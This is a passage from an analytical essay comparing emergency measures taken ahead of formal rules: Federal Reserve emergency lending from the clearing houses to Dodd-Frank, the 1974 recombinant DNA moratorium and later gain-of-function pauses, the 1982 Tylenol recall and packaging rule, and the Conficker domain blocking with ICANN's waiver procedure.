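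### What the Federal Reserve copied and rejected

The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 created twelve regional Reserve Banks under a Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Moen and Tallman describe clearing-house certificates as the predecessor of the Reserve Banks' ordinary loans to banks.

| Feature | Clearing-house certificates | Aldrich-Vreeland Act, 1908 | Federal Reserve Act, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
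| Who decides | A committee of member banks | A bankers' association applies and the Treasury approves | A regional Reserve Bank, under the Board |
| Who can borrow | Clearing-house members | Qualifying national banks | Member banks; national banks must join and state banks may |
| What the borrower pledges | Stocks, bonds and business debts | Bonds and business debts | Mainly short-term business and farm debts, but not loans for trading in shares |
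| What it receives | Certificates for payments between banks | Banknotes | A balance at the Reserve Bank, or banknotes |
| Who bears a loss | All members jointly | The association's members jointly | The Reserve Bank |
| Duration | Until the panic ends | To 1914, then 1915 | Reserve Banks chartered for twenty years |

When Congress created the Federal Reserve, it kept the clearinghouses' lending against collateral, bank examinations and regional organisation. It replaced the members' guarantee and their vote in each panic with a permanent lender. It excluded loans for share trading because many reformers blamed speculation for the panics. The Reserve Banks' twenty-year charters were in effect a long sunset clause, which Congress removed in 1927.

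### Why the power went to a public body

The 1907 panic began among trust companies, which the clearing house would not help. Morgan tried for weeks to organise them into a mutual-aid system, but Financial History (2023) reports that they repeatedly resisted, and attributes this to the difficulty of getting a large and varied group to act together. Moen and Tallman argue that New York's leading bankers came to value a central bank more because the panic had started outside the clearing house's membership. A central bank could also create money, whereas a private rescuer could only move existing cash.

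These are reasons for a central bank but not for government control of one. Aldrich's first full plan would have left bankers largely in charge. Meanwhile, a House committee was investigating the concentration of credit in a few firms. In 1912 Morgan told the committee that a man he did not trust could not borrow from him, whatever collateral he offered. That may be a sensible rule for a private lender, but it is alarming when one lender can decide whether a city's financial firms survive. President Woodrow Wilson, who took office in 1913, insisted that bankers have no seats of their own on the Board.

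The bankers received an advisory council instead, and kept much of their influence in the regions. Member banks own the Reserve Banks' stock and elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors. Strong, who had examined Knickerbocker for Morgan, became the first head of the New York Reserve Bank. In a Cato Institute essay, the economist George Selgin argues that the big New York banks captured the reform movement and used it to protect their profits. The appointments support his claim that these banks had influence. But if the banks had fully controlled the result, they would probably have kept bankers on the Board, as Aldrich had wanted.

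Cannon had instead proposed that the federal government charter the clearing houses and leave them in charge of emergency lending. Timberlake also thinks Congress should have legalised what the banks were doing. He blames the panics on bad laws, especially the reserve requirements that stopped banks from using much of their cash when they needed it. He points out that clearing houses never caused inflation or lost money on their emergency loans. The failure of thousands of banks under the Federal Reserve in the early 1930s strengthens his case. But he does not show how a members' association would have protected the trust companies. The clearing house was also slow to start emergency lending in 1907 and left depositors short of cash for two months.

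### From Bear Stearns to the Dodd-Frank Act

The Reserve Banks could at first lend only to member banks, so a panic among other firms remained a problem. In 1932 Congress added section 13(3), which allowed loans to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Five members of the Board had to approve, and the borrower had to offer adequate security and show that it could not get credit elsewhere. In 2008 the Federal Reserve revived this obscure provision to lend to financial firms other than banks for the first time since the 1930s (Labonte, *Federal Reserve*, 2015).

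In March 2008 lenders stopped funding Bear Stearns, an investment bank. The Federal Reserve financed about $29 billion of its mortgage assets so that JPMorgan Chase, the successor to Morgan's firm, would buy the rest. In September Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt without a rescue. The next day the Federal Reserve offered the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for an almost 80 per cent stake. Officials said Lehman had lacked the collateral the law required, but some economists dispute this. Moen and Tallman compare Lehman's failure with Knickerbocker's closure because each began the worst phase of its crisis. A public institution now made these decisions, but people still argued over why one firm received help and another did not.

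The loans differed from the clearing-house certificates because a statute already allowed emergency lending. It was less clear that the law allowed the government to take a stake in AIG. A federal court ruled in 2015 that section 13(3) did not, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. An appeals court later held that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim, so the question of authority remained open.

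The Federal Reserve also opened lending programmes for whole groups of firms, and Congress treated these more kindly than the rescues of single companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 contained the power in several ways:

- The Federal Reserve may lend only through a programme with broad-based eligibility, and not to save a particular company from bankruptcy. Its own rule of 2015 requires at least five eligible firms.
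- The Treasury secretary must approve each programme beforehand.
- Insolvent firms may not borrow, and collateral must be sufficient to protect taxpayers.
- The Federal Reserve must report to Congress and, after a delay, publish the borrowers' names.

In the same Act, Congress created a procedure for winding down a large failing financial firm. The Federal Reserve (2020) links the two changes because regulators who could close such a firm in an orderly way would have less need to lend to it.

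### Do the limits make the next rescue harder?

Critics first attacked the new limits as too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2015) quotes Jeb Hensarling, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, as saying that Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed" to rein in emergency lending. In November 2015 the House passed a bill that would also have required approval from three quarters of the regional Reserve Bank presidents, limited loans to financial firms and set a formula for above-market interest rates. Federal Reserve Chair Janet Yellen replied that the bill would "essentially repeal" the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis. The bill did not become law.

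Her objection had some force because a panic can spread faster than a committee can decide. Knickerbocker closed before its examiners could determine whether it was solvent, and a strict solvency test would have caused the same difficulty in 2008. Supporters of tighter rules answer that firms take greater risks if they expect a rescue, and that unelected officials should not choose which companies survive.

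The Federal Reserve's response to two later crises suggests that it can still lend broadly. In March 2020 it obtained Treasury approval for several programmes within days of the pandemic disrupting financial markets. In March 2023 it announced another, open to banks generally, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. But the Treasury can refuse its approval. In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of the pandemic programmes beyond the end of the year, although the Federal Reserve said publicly that it wanted to keep them all.

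Publishing borrowers' names may discourage firms from applying, since a firm that needs emergency money looks weak. Gorton and Tallman describe how clearing houses had dealt with this by no longer releasing figures for individual banks during panics, so that depositors could not single out the weakest. Dodd-Frank compromises by delaying publication, but a firm that expects another run may still worry about what depositors will read later.

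The crises of 2020 and 2023 did not include the hardest case, a single large firm outside the banking system whose failure threatens others. The Federal Reserve could no longer lend to such a firm as it did to AIG, and by the end of 2024 regulators had never used the winding-down procedure meant to replace such loans. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) proposed a new framework for lending to firms that are not banks. The ban on single-firm loans will have done little harm if the winding-down procedure works, but if it fails during a panic, officials will have to ask Congress for a rescue or act without clear authority again.

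## The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists went from an unofficial request to an official rule in under two years, whereas American bankers relied on their own emergency measures for half a century before Congress replaced those measures. In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, made detailed safety rules a condition of its grants. Congress debated a law on the subject but never passed one.

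### The experiments that caused concern

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make it using enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences, often leaving short ends that stick to any matching end. A researcher could use the same enzyme to cut a gene out of a frog's DNA and to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. The matching ends paired up, a second enzyme sealed them, and the researcher put the enlarged plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the frog gene along with its own DNA each time it divided.

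The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In 1971 other biologists warned him that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the wider problem, and Berg chaired its committee.

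### The letter of July 1974

On July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*, asking scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they lacked, or create new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked only for caution about putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, although many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses.

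The scientists who called for the moratorium set no end date for it; it was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. But they did plan for its end by requesting an international meeting early the next year and an NIH committee to test the hazards and write guidelines. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

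The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method, so the request restricted some signatories' own research. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this claim rests on the absence of any known breach. It is still plausible, because few laboratories had mastered the technique, their members knew one another's work, and they had to wait only seven months for the meeting.

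### Asilomar and the scale of containment

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The National Library of Medicine puts the number of scientists at 150, while TIME's *DOOMSDAY* gives 134. Lawyers and journalists also attended. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the discussions as "contentious and grueling".

The participants agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives two principles for choosing them. Researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

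| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
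| High | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too serious to attempt yet | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Deferral |

The participants also deferred experiments with more than ten litres of culture if the recombinant DNA could make harmful products. Tumour-virus experiments, which Berg's committee had asked everyone to stop, could now go ahead under moderate containment with weakened bacteria.

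These bacteria were the meeting's main technical advance. Air locks and gloves depend on staff using them properly, but a strain that cannot survive in nature should die even if somebody spills it. The participants expected such strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude if researchers tested them first. They knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, so they treated the risk categories as provisional and planned to start with high safety standards and revise them as evidence came in.

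### How a request became a condition of funding

The advisory committee that NIH had set up in October 1974 turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued on June 23, 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three grades of biological containment. They also banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA. Universities had to set up committees to check the safety of the work.

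NIH could enforce the guidelines without a new statute because it made compliance a condition of funding and could suspend or withdraw a university's grants for a breach. Scientists who ignored the 1974 letter had risked only their colleagues' disapproval. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with cells containing recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost some of his NIH funding as a result.

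NIH's means of detecting violations were weaker than its penalty for them. It relied heavily on researchers and their universities to report problems. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the resulting bacteria, but the public learned of the episode only months later.

NIH (2026) still describes the guidelines as a "term and condition of award", so companies without federal grants fell outside them. Britain avoided this gap in 1978 by using its workplace safety law to require anyone planning genetic manipulation, including companies, to notify the authorities.

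American companies came under the guidelines indirectly. Many worked with universities, and from 1978 NIH required a funded institution to apply the guidelines to all its recombinant DNA work, whoever paid for it. In 1980 NIH opened a voluntary programme for companies, with protection for their trade secrets. The drug maker Eli Lilly sought NIH's agreement before growing insulin-producing bacteria in volumes above ten litres, though no federal law obliged it to. Companies wanted to reassure investors and neighbours, and they needed product approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which had announced in 1978 that it intended to require compliance with the guidelines. Some city governments made compliance compulsory.

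### Cambridge and the failed federal bills

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of physical containment, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci supported them. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 research, and later extended it. The council appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and a businessman, to hear both sides.

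In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 work with more precautions than NIH required, such as checking whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers' intestines. In February the council adopted an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including private companies, which the grant conditions did not cover. The ordinance also added a local biohazards committee and banned P4 work.

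Members of Congress proposed to close the same gap nationally. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy backed a bill to put public and private research under a national commission separate from NIH, while a rival House bill would have left more control with the existing health department. Legislators also disagreed over whether cities could impose stricter rules. Scientists' organisations, notably the American Society for Microbiology, lobbied hard against heavy regulation, arguing that Congress was about to fix rules in law just as new evidence was lowering the estimated risk. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, and none of the later bills became law.

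### Relaxing the rules

Much of that evidence concerned *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain in general use. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen by accident, because it colonises the gut poorly and lacks many traits that a pathogen needs. NIH scientists also tested one of the original worries by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The virus DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

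NIH lowered the containment levels in 1978 and reduced them much further over the next few years. By the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. In 1982 NIH considered making the whole code voluntary, but kept it as a condition of funding.

NIH could revise a grant condition without a vote in Congress, so it was easier to relax than a statute would have been. This also would have let NIH weaken it for bad reasons. The published experiments support the reductions for K-12, though they tested only some of the possible combinations of genes and hosts.

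### Who should define the risk?

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. They asked how to do the research safely, but not whether to do it or who would benefit. Critics such as the activist group Science for the People thought laboratory workers and the public should have had a say. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the participants to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. NIH then took charge of regulating research that it also funded and wanted to succeed, with advice from a committee made up mostly of scientists. In 1978 the government enlarged the committee, adding more members from outside science.

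The scientists' defenders reply that in 1974 hardly anyone else understood the experiments well enough to say which were dangerous. A legislature would also have taken too long, as Congress's later slowness showed. A narrow question also had a practical advantage, because experiments could help answer it.

This is a good defence of the letter but a weaker defence of scientists' continuing control. The Cambridge board needed only about five months to understand the issue, and its members neither panicked nor simply approved Harvard's plans. But they started from guidelines that experts had already written, so Cambridge is better evidence for public review of technical rules than for leaving experts out.

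### The influenza pause of 2012

By 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Kawaoka's virus combined H5N1 with a human strain. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

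In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in research to make H5N1 more transmissible. Berg's committee had asked for a halt before anyone had done most of the experiments it feared, whereas the influenza researchers stopped after the contested viruses existed, partly to gain time to explain the benefits of their work. No equivalent of Asilomar produced rules that both sides accepted. The advisory board reversed its advice in March, and both papers appeared by June.

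The researchers ended the pause after a year, in January 2013, but said that those working in the United States or with American funding should wait until the government had set its conditions. Their main funder, rather than the researchers themselves, then controlled when such work could resume.

| Year | Who imposed the pause | What it stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molecular biologists | Two types of recombinant DNA experiment | Asilomar replaced most of it with containment rules after seven months |
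| 2012 | Influenza researchers | Making H5N1 more transmissible | They lifted it after a year, except where US conditions were still pending |
| 2014 | The US government, as funder | Experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | NIH lifted it in December 2017 |
| 2025 | The US president, by executive order | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Still in force in November 2026 |

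### From extra review to a funding ban

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, which in the disputed cases make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. In March 2012 the US government ordered agencies to review certain experiments with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and in 2014 it gave universities duties of their own. Accidents in federal laboratories that year also helped prompt the funding pause of October 2014. When NIH lifted the pause, it added a review before funding decisions, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

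A broader review policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect in May 2025, but on May 5 President Donald Trump signed an order to replace it and stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. According to an NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine, the agency would terminate support for such work by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or places with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it was an odd main target for a policy against pandemics.

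The replacement is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if "significant negative societal consequences" could follow. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and thinks it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

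Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens, whereas this one can apply to any biological agent. If a project has only the potential to lead to one of the seven outcomes, a single government-wide review body must examine it before an agency decides whether to fund it. Researchers must attest in writing to how they have classified their work. Those who break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) adds that institutions could face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who obtain money through false statements.

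Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. His worry is reasonable. The policy bans dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but a footnote to the definition includes an instruction to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit would exempt an experiment from the ban. The American Society for Microbiology, which had fought the bills of the 1970s, objected that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

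Private funding remains the main gap. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research would take "additional statutory action". Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must monitor and report relevant work paid for by others. Those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The government warns that not doing so may affect their chances of federal funding later, but this matters little to a company that never intends to apply.

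NIH is also preparing to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its draft, published in August 2026 with NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend them from recombinant and synthetic DNA to biohazards generally, including natural pathogens that cause human disease. Any institution with NIH funding would have to apply the new policy to all its relevant research, whoever funds it. For institutions without NIH funding, the agency asked the public how to encourage voluntary compliance.

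The gain-of-function policy sets a deadline of 120 days for agencies' guidance in one passage and 180 in another. NIH adopted the shorter deadline in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and kept the flagged projects paused until its own requirements were ready. In late November 2026, after the 120 days had passed, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still listed those projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

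## Tylenol, Conficker and Facebook: companies acting before regulators

NIH could set rules for researchers because it funded their work, but it had little power over companies it did not fund. Companies also take emergency measures of their own. After someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, Johnson & Johnson withdrew the capsules throughout the United States, and within weeks the government required tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription. In 2009 Microsoft and several internet companies blocked web addresses that the Conficker worm was about to use, and the body that coordinates domain names then wrote a procedure for similar emergencies. In 2021 Facebook suspended President Donald Trump indefinitely and referred the decision to a review board it had created.

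### The Tylenol recall

Starting in late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules that contained cyanide. The capsules were sold as Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller made by McNeil Consumer Products, a Johnson & Johnson company. Arthur Hull Hayes, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the recall to a House subcommittee on October 15. The Alaska State Legislature (1983) kept his testimony with the papers for its own bill against tampering.

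McNeil widened the recall in steps. On September 30 it withdrew one production lot nationwide. The next day it withdrew a second lot and every Extra-Strength capsule in greater Chicago. On October 4 the FDA learned of a man in Oroville, California, who had fallen ill after taking capsules that turned out to contain strychnine. McNeil then told retailers across the country to remove all Extra-Strength and Regular Strength capsules from their shelves.

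HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) values the recalled stock at $100 million. It says the recall covered all Tylenol products, but Hayes mentioned only capsules. FTLOScience's *Why Is Tamper-Proof Packaging Important* reports that more than 31 million bottles were recalled and that Tylenol's market share fell to 8 per cent. Johnson & Johnson also opened a hotline and offered a $100,000 reward for catching the poisoner.

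Johnson & Johnson did not need permission to withdraw its own product. The FDA had no general power to order a drug recall, but it could warn the public, and did so on the first day. Alan Hilburg, a public relations adviser to the company, later said he had concluded that people would judge Johnson & Johnson by its response rather than by the cause of the deaths. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) credits that response with setting a new standard for crisis communications. Judging by the dates, the company seems to have acted more gradually than this reputation implies, since it removed all the capsules nationwide only after poison had turned up in a second state.

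The FDA meanwhile tested more than 1.5 million capsules and found one poisoned bottle on a shelf near Chicago. Its inspectors concluded that someone had tampered with the capsules after they left the factories, most likely in the shops. Their evidence was that the poisoned lots came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, and that cyanide starts to damage a gelatin capsule within about a week, while the lots had left the plants well before that. Any other company's capsules would have been just as easy to poison.

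### The packaging regulation and the law of 1983

There was no federal standard for tamper-resistant packaging in 1982. The FDA could already regulate how companies made and packed drugs, including the containers that protected them from foreseeable contamination. Hayes acknowledged that the agency had not written the existing regulations with tampering in mind, but he argued that good manufacturing practice should now cover it. The FDA could therefore act without waiting for Congress.

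In early October, Hayes asked the Proprietary Association, which represented makers of non-prescription drugs, to form a committee on the problem. Its technical experts met on October 7 and 11 and identified types of packaging they considered tamper-resistant. On November 5, little more than five weeks after the first deaths, the FDA published a final regulation and invited comments only afterwards.

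| Subject | What Johnson & Johnson did | What the regulation required |
|---|---|---|
| Stock already in shops | Withdrew Tylenol capsules | No recall; older packages could stay on sale until February 1984 |
| New package | Three seals: glued box flaps, plastic around the cap, foil over the bottle's mouth | A barrier or indicator that would visibly show tampering |
| Label | Warned buyers about broken seals | A statement telling buyers which protective feature to look for |
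| Products | Tylenol first, with reviews at its other companies | Nearly all non-prescription drugs except skin products, toothpaste and insulin; also mouthwashes and some other cosmetics |
| Timing | Showed the new package on November 11, 1982 and shipped it from December | Packaging from February 1983 for most products and May for tablets; labels from May |

Johnson & Johnson thus went further than the regulation required on its own product, while the regulation also covered its competitors. The company first showed its new package six days after the regulation appeared, so the FDA cannot simply have made a finished Tylenol package compulsory. The company and the agency had worked on the problem at the same time, partly through the same trade association.

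The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) reported that the pharmaceutical industry backed the regulation. It did so partly because it feared losing customers, since buyers who had stopped trusting one brand of capsule might stop trusting them all. Johnson & Johnson's *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982), sent to the health secretary two days before the regulation appeared, called a uniform federal rule necessary to restore consumer confidence.

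Local laws were another reason. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had already passed an ordinance requiring sealed containers, and the city was considering its own. Hayes warned that conflicting rules could make it impossible in practice to sell a product nationally. The federal regulation overrode the local ones and applied to every manufacturer, so no company would be at a disadvantage from being the only one to pay for seals. The industry had also helped define what counted as tamper-resistant, and companies could choose among several designs.

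Johnson & Johnson had an additional commercial interest in the regulation, because it was already redesigning its packages and the regulation required its rivals to bear a similar cost. The letter lists an obligation to employees and stockholders to restore "a major segment" of the business. This interest explains why the company asked for the regulation so readily, though it does not make the regulation a bad one.

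Hayes had told Congress that no package could be tamper-proof. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a cyanide-laced Tylenol capsule from a sealed package. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling all its non-prescription capsules and promoted caplets, which are solid tablets shaped like capsules. Citeline's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time* lists the withdrawn products, which included cold and sinus medicines as well as Tylenol.

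In 1989 the FDA required two protective features on packages of hard gelatin capsules unless the capsules themselves had a seal, but it did not follow the company by banning capsules. FDA (1998) tightened the rule again by requiring a seal on every such capsule, and it replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident". The new term was more accurate because a seal helps buyers notice tampering but does not stop a determined poisoner.

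Nobody has ever been charged with the Chicago murders, but Congress responded to them by passing the Federal Anti-Tampering Act in October 1983. The Act made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products in reckless disregard of the danger to others, and allowed a life sentence if someone died. It also covered threats to tamper and false reports of tampering. It placed no duty on manufacturers, so the packaging rule still rested on the FDA's older powers.

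### Blocking Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in October, but millions of computers did not have it. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network that an outsider can control without the owners' knowledge.

To control the botnet, Conficker's creators needed a place where the infected computers could collect instructions. Defenders could easily have found and shut down a fixed web address, so the worm generated a new list of 250 addresses every day. Its creators could work out the same list in advance, register one of the addresses and leave instructions there.

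Security researchers took the worm apart and learned to predict its lists of domain names too, so they could register the names first. They pointed the names at sinkholes, servers they controlled that recorded which computers connected. This kept the worm's creators from sending instructions and let the researchers see how far the worm had spread.

At first a security company, Support Intelligence, registered up to 500 of Conficker's domain names a day with its own money. On January 28, 2009, one of its researchers asked the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) for financial help. ICANN is a private non-profit that coordinates domain names, largely through contracts with the companies that run and sell them. Its managers and lawyers met Microsoft, the FBI and other researchers in Atlanta on February 3, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010).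 The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, which keep the master lists of names with those endings, also attended and volunteered to block Conficker's names directly.

Blocking the names conflicted with the registries' contracts. A registry was supposed to leave the sale of names to separate companies called registrars, and could register names to itself only through one of them. Each registration normally also incurred a fee to ICANN. According to ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request*, the blocking would "technically be a breach of contract", and the registries needed reassurance that they would not be penalized. ICANN approved the blocking verbally and waived the fees, according to its *Expedited Registry Security Request Process Posted* (2009).

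ICANN could settle the problem this quickly because it was the other party to the contracts. It could not waive anyone else's rights, such as those of a person who already owned a name that Conficker generated. Members of the group checked such names and had suspicious sites taken down, and they sometimes made mistakes. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that complaints were rare and that the group restored legitimate sites promptly. But the study relied on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, and not on interviews with the owners of blocked sites. It acknowledged that some people might question the group's authority to take down sites without regulatory oversight.

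By February 12 the group had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days. The worm's creators responded with a new version that, from April 1, would choose from 50,000 names a day across more than 100 endings. Most of these were national endings such as .fr and .in. SecurityWeek points out that the registries for these endings generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and must follow local law. Some registries refused to block names without a court order. China agreed quickly, though some analysts believed it took over names already in use without checking who owned them.

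Most national registries eventually cooperated, but the defence was never complete. In March the group mistakenly left two domain names unregistered, and more computers downloaded the new version of the worm. That version also let infected machines pass files directly to one another, which made the blocking less useful. In October 2009 about seven million computers were still infected. The worm's creators never launched the large attack people had feared, and most of the members interviewed thought the blocking had prevented one. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how much harm the group averted because nobody knew what the creators had intended.

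### ICANN's procedure for the next emergency

An anonymous security expert quoted by Piscitello thought people get some leeway the first time they break the rules, but face higher stakes the second time. The clearing houses had faced the same uncertainty whenever they issued emergency money before 1913. ICANN removed much of this uncertainty for the registries on October 1, 2009, when it opened the Expedited Registry Security Request. The procedure took effect immediately, and ICANN took comments afterwards, as the FDA had done with its packaging rule.

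A registry that faces a present or imminent security threat can ask ICANN to suspend a specific contract term for as long as the response requires. If it cannot wait, it can act first and apply for a retroactive waiver. ICANN thus made retroactive approval part of its ordinary rules but did not guarantee it, so a registry that acts on a false alarm could still be in breach of its contract.

ICANN extended the procedure to registrars in August 2021 and renamed it the Security Response Waiver. ICANN's *Security Response Waiver (SRW) Requests for Registrars* sets out the current steps:

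1. The registrar describes the incident and its response, names the contract terms it wants waived, and says whether it has already acted.
2. ICANN reviews the request and may check the facts with the police or a security researcher.
3. ICANN replies in writing within 15 calendar days of receiving all the information, or sooner if the registrar needs a waiver before it can act. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
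4. ICANN and the registrar may prepare a report on the incident, which they can publish after removing confidential details.

Fessenden (2022), an ICANN director, told registries that they had often used the procedure, together with law enforcement, to disrupt botnets, some with hundreds of thousands of devices. ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request Process* records no refusals in 2019 or 2020. The registries may have asked only in good cases, or ICANN may not have examined their requests very hard. Publishing the incident reports is optional, so outsiders have little evidence to tell which.

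InternetNews.me found it odd that waivers would often come after the event, and that the procedure covers court orders, which would override ICANN's contracts anyway. The second objection is partly right, but a waiver still helps a company that has obeyed a court, because it settles the fees and prevents a later dispute with ICANN. It does not protect the company from a lawsuit by someone whose website it wrongly blocked, and it does not help most national registries.

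### Microsoft goes to court first

Piscitello observed that when a worm generates new domain names every day, waiting even a day for a court order can hamper the response. A company has time to go to court when criminals rely on a fixed set of names. In February 2010, Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet that sent spam, in a federal court in Virginia. The judge issued a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, who could otherwise have moved the botnet. VeriSign, the registry for .com, then cut off 277 domains.

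Federal court rules limit such orders. The applicant must show that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow and explain why it should not have to notify the other side. It must normally also provide security to compensate anyone the court wrongly restrains. The order expires after 14 days at most unless the judge extends it or the defendants agree to a longer period, so the company must return to court to keep control of the names for longer.

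Microsoft used the method repeatedly. In February 2011 it sued the operators of another spam botnet, Rustock, partly for misusing its trademarks. The case stayed secret until the following month, when Microsoft's staff, accompanied by US marshals, seized servers from hosting companies in several American cities. Microsoft had no police powers, but the court order gave it a legal basis for interfering with other people's property, which the Conficker group had mostly lacked.

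A judge who hears only one side can still approve a harmful measure. In June 2014 a federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take over more than twenty domain names belonging to a company called No-IP. Criminals were using No-IP's free service, but so were many ordinary customers. Microsoft planned to filter out the malicious traffic and let the rest through, but its system failed, and large numbers of legitimate users lost their connections. No-IP said that Microsoft had never asked it to deal with the problem. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the names within days and settled the case. The court order made the takeover lawful, but the judge had no way to test Microsoft's filtering system.

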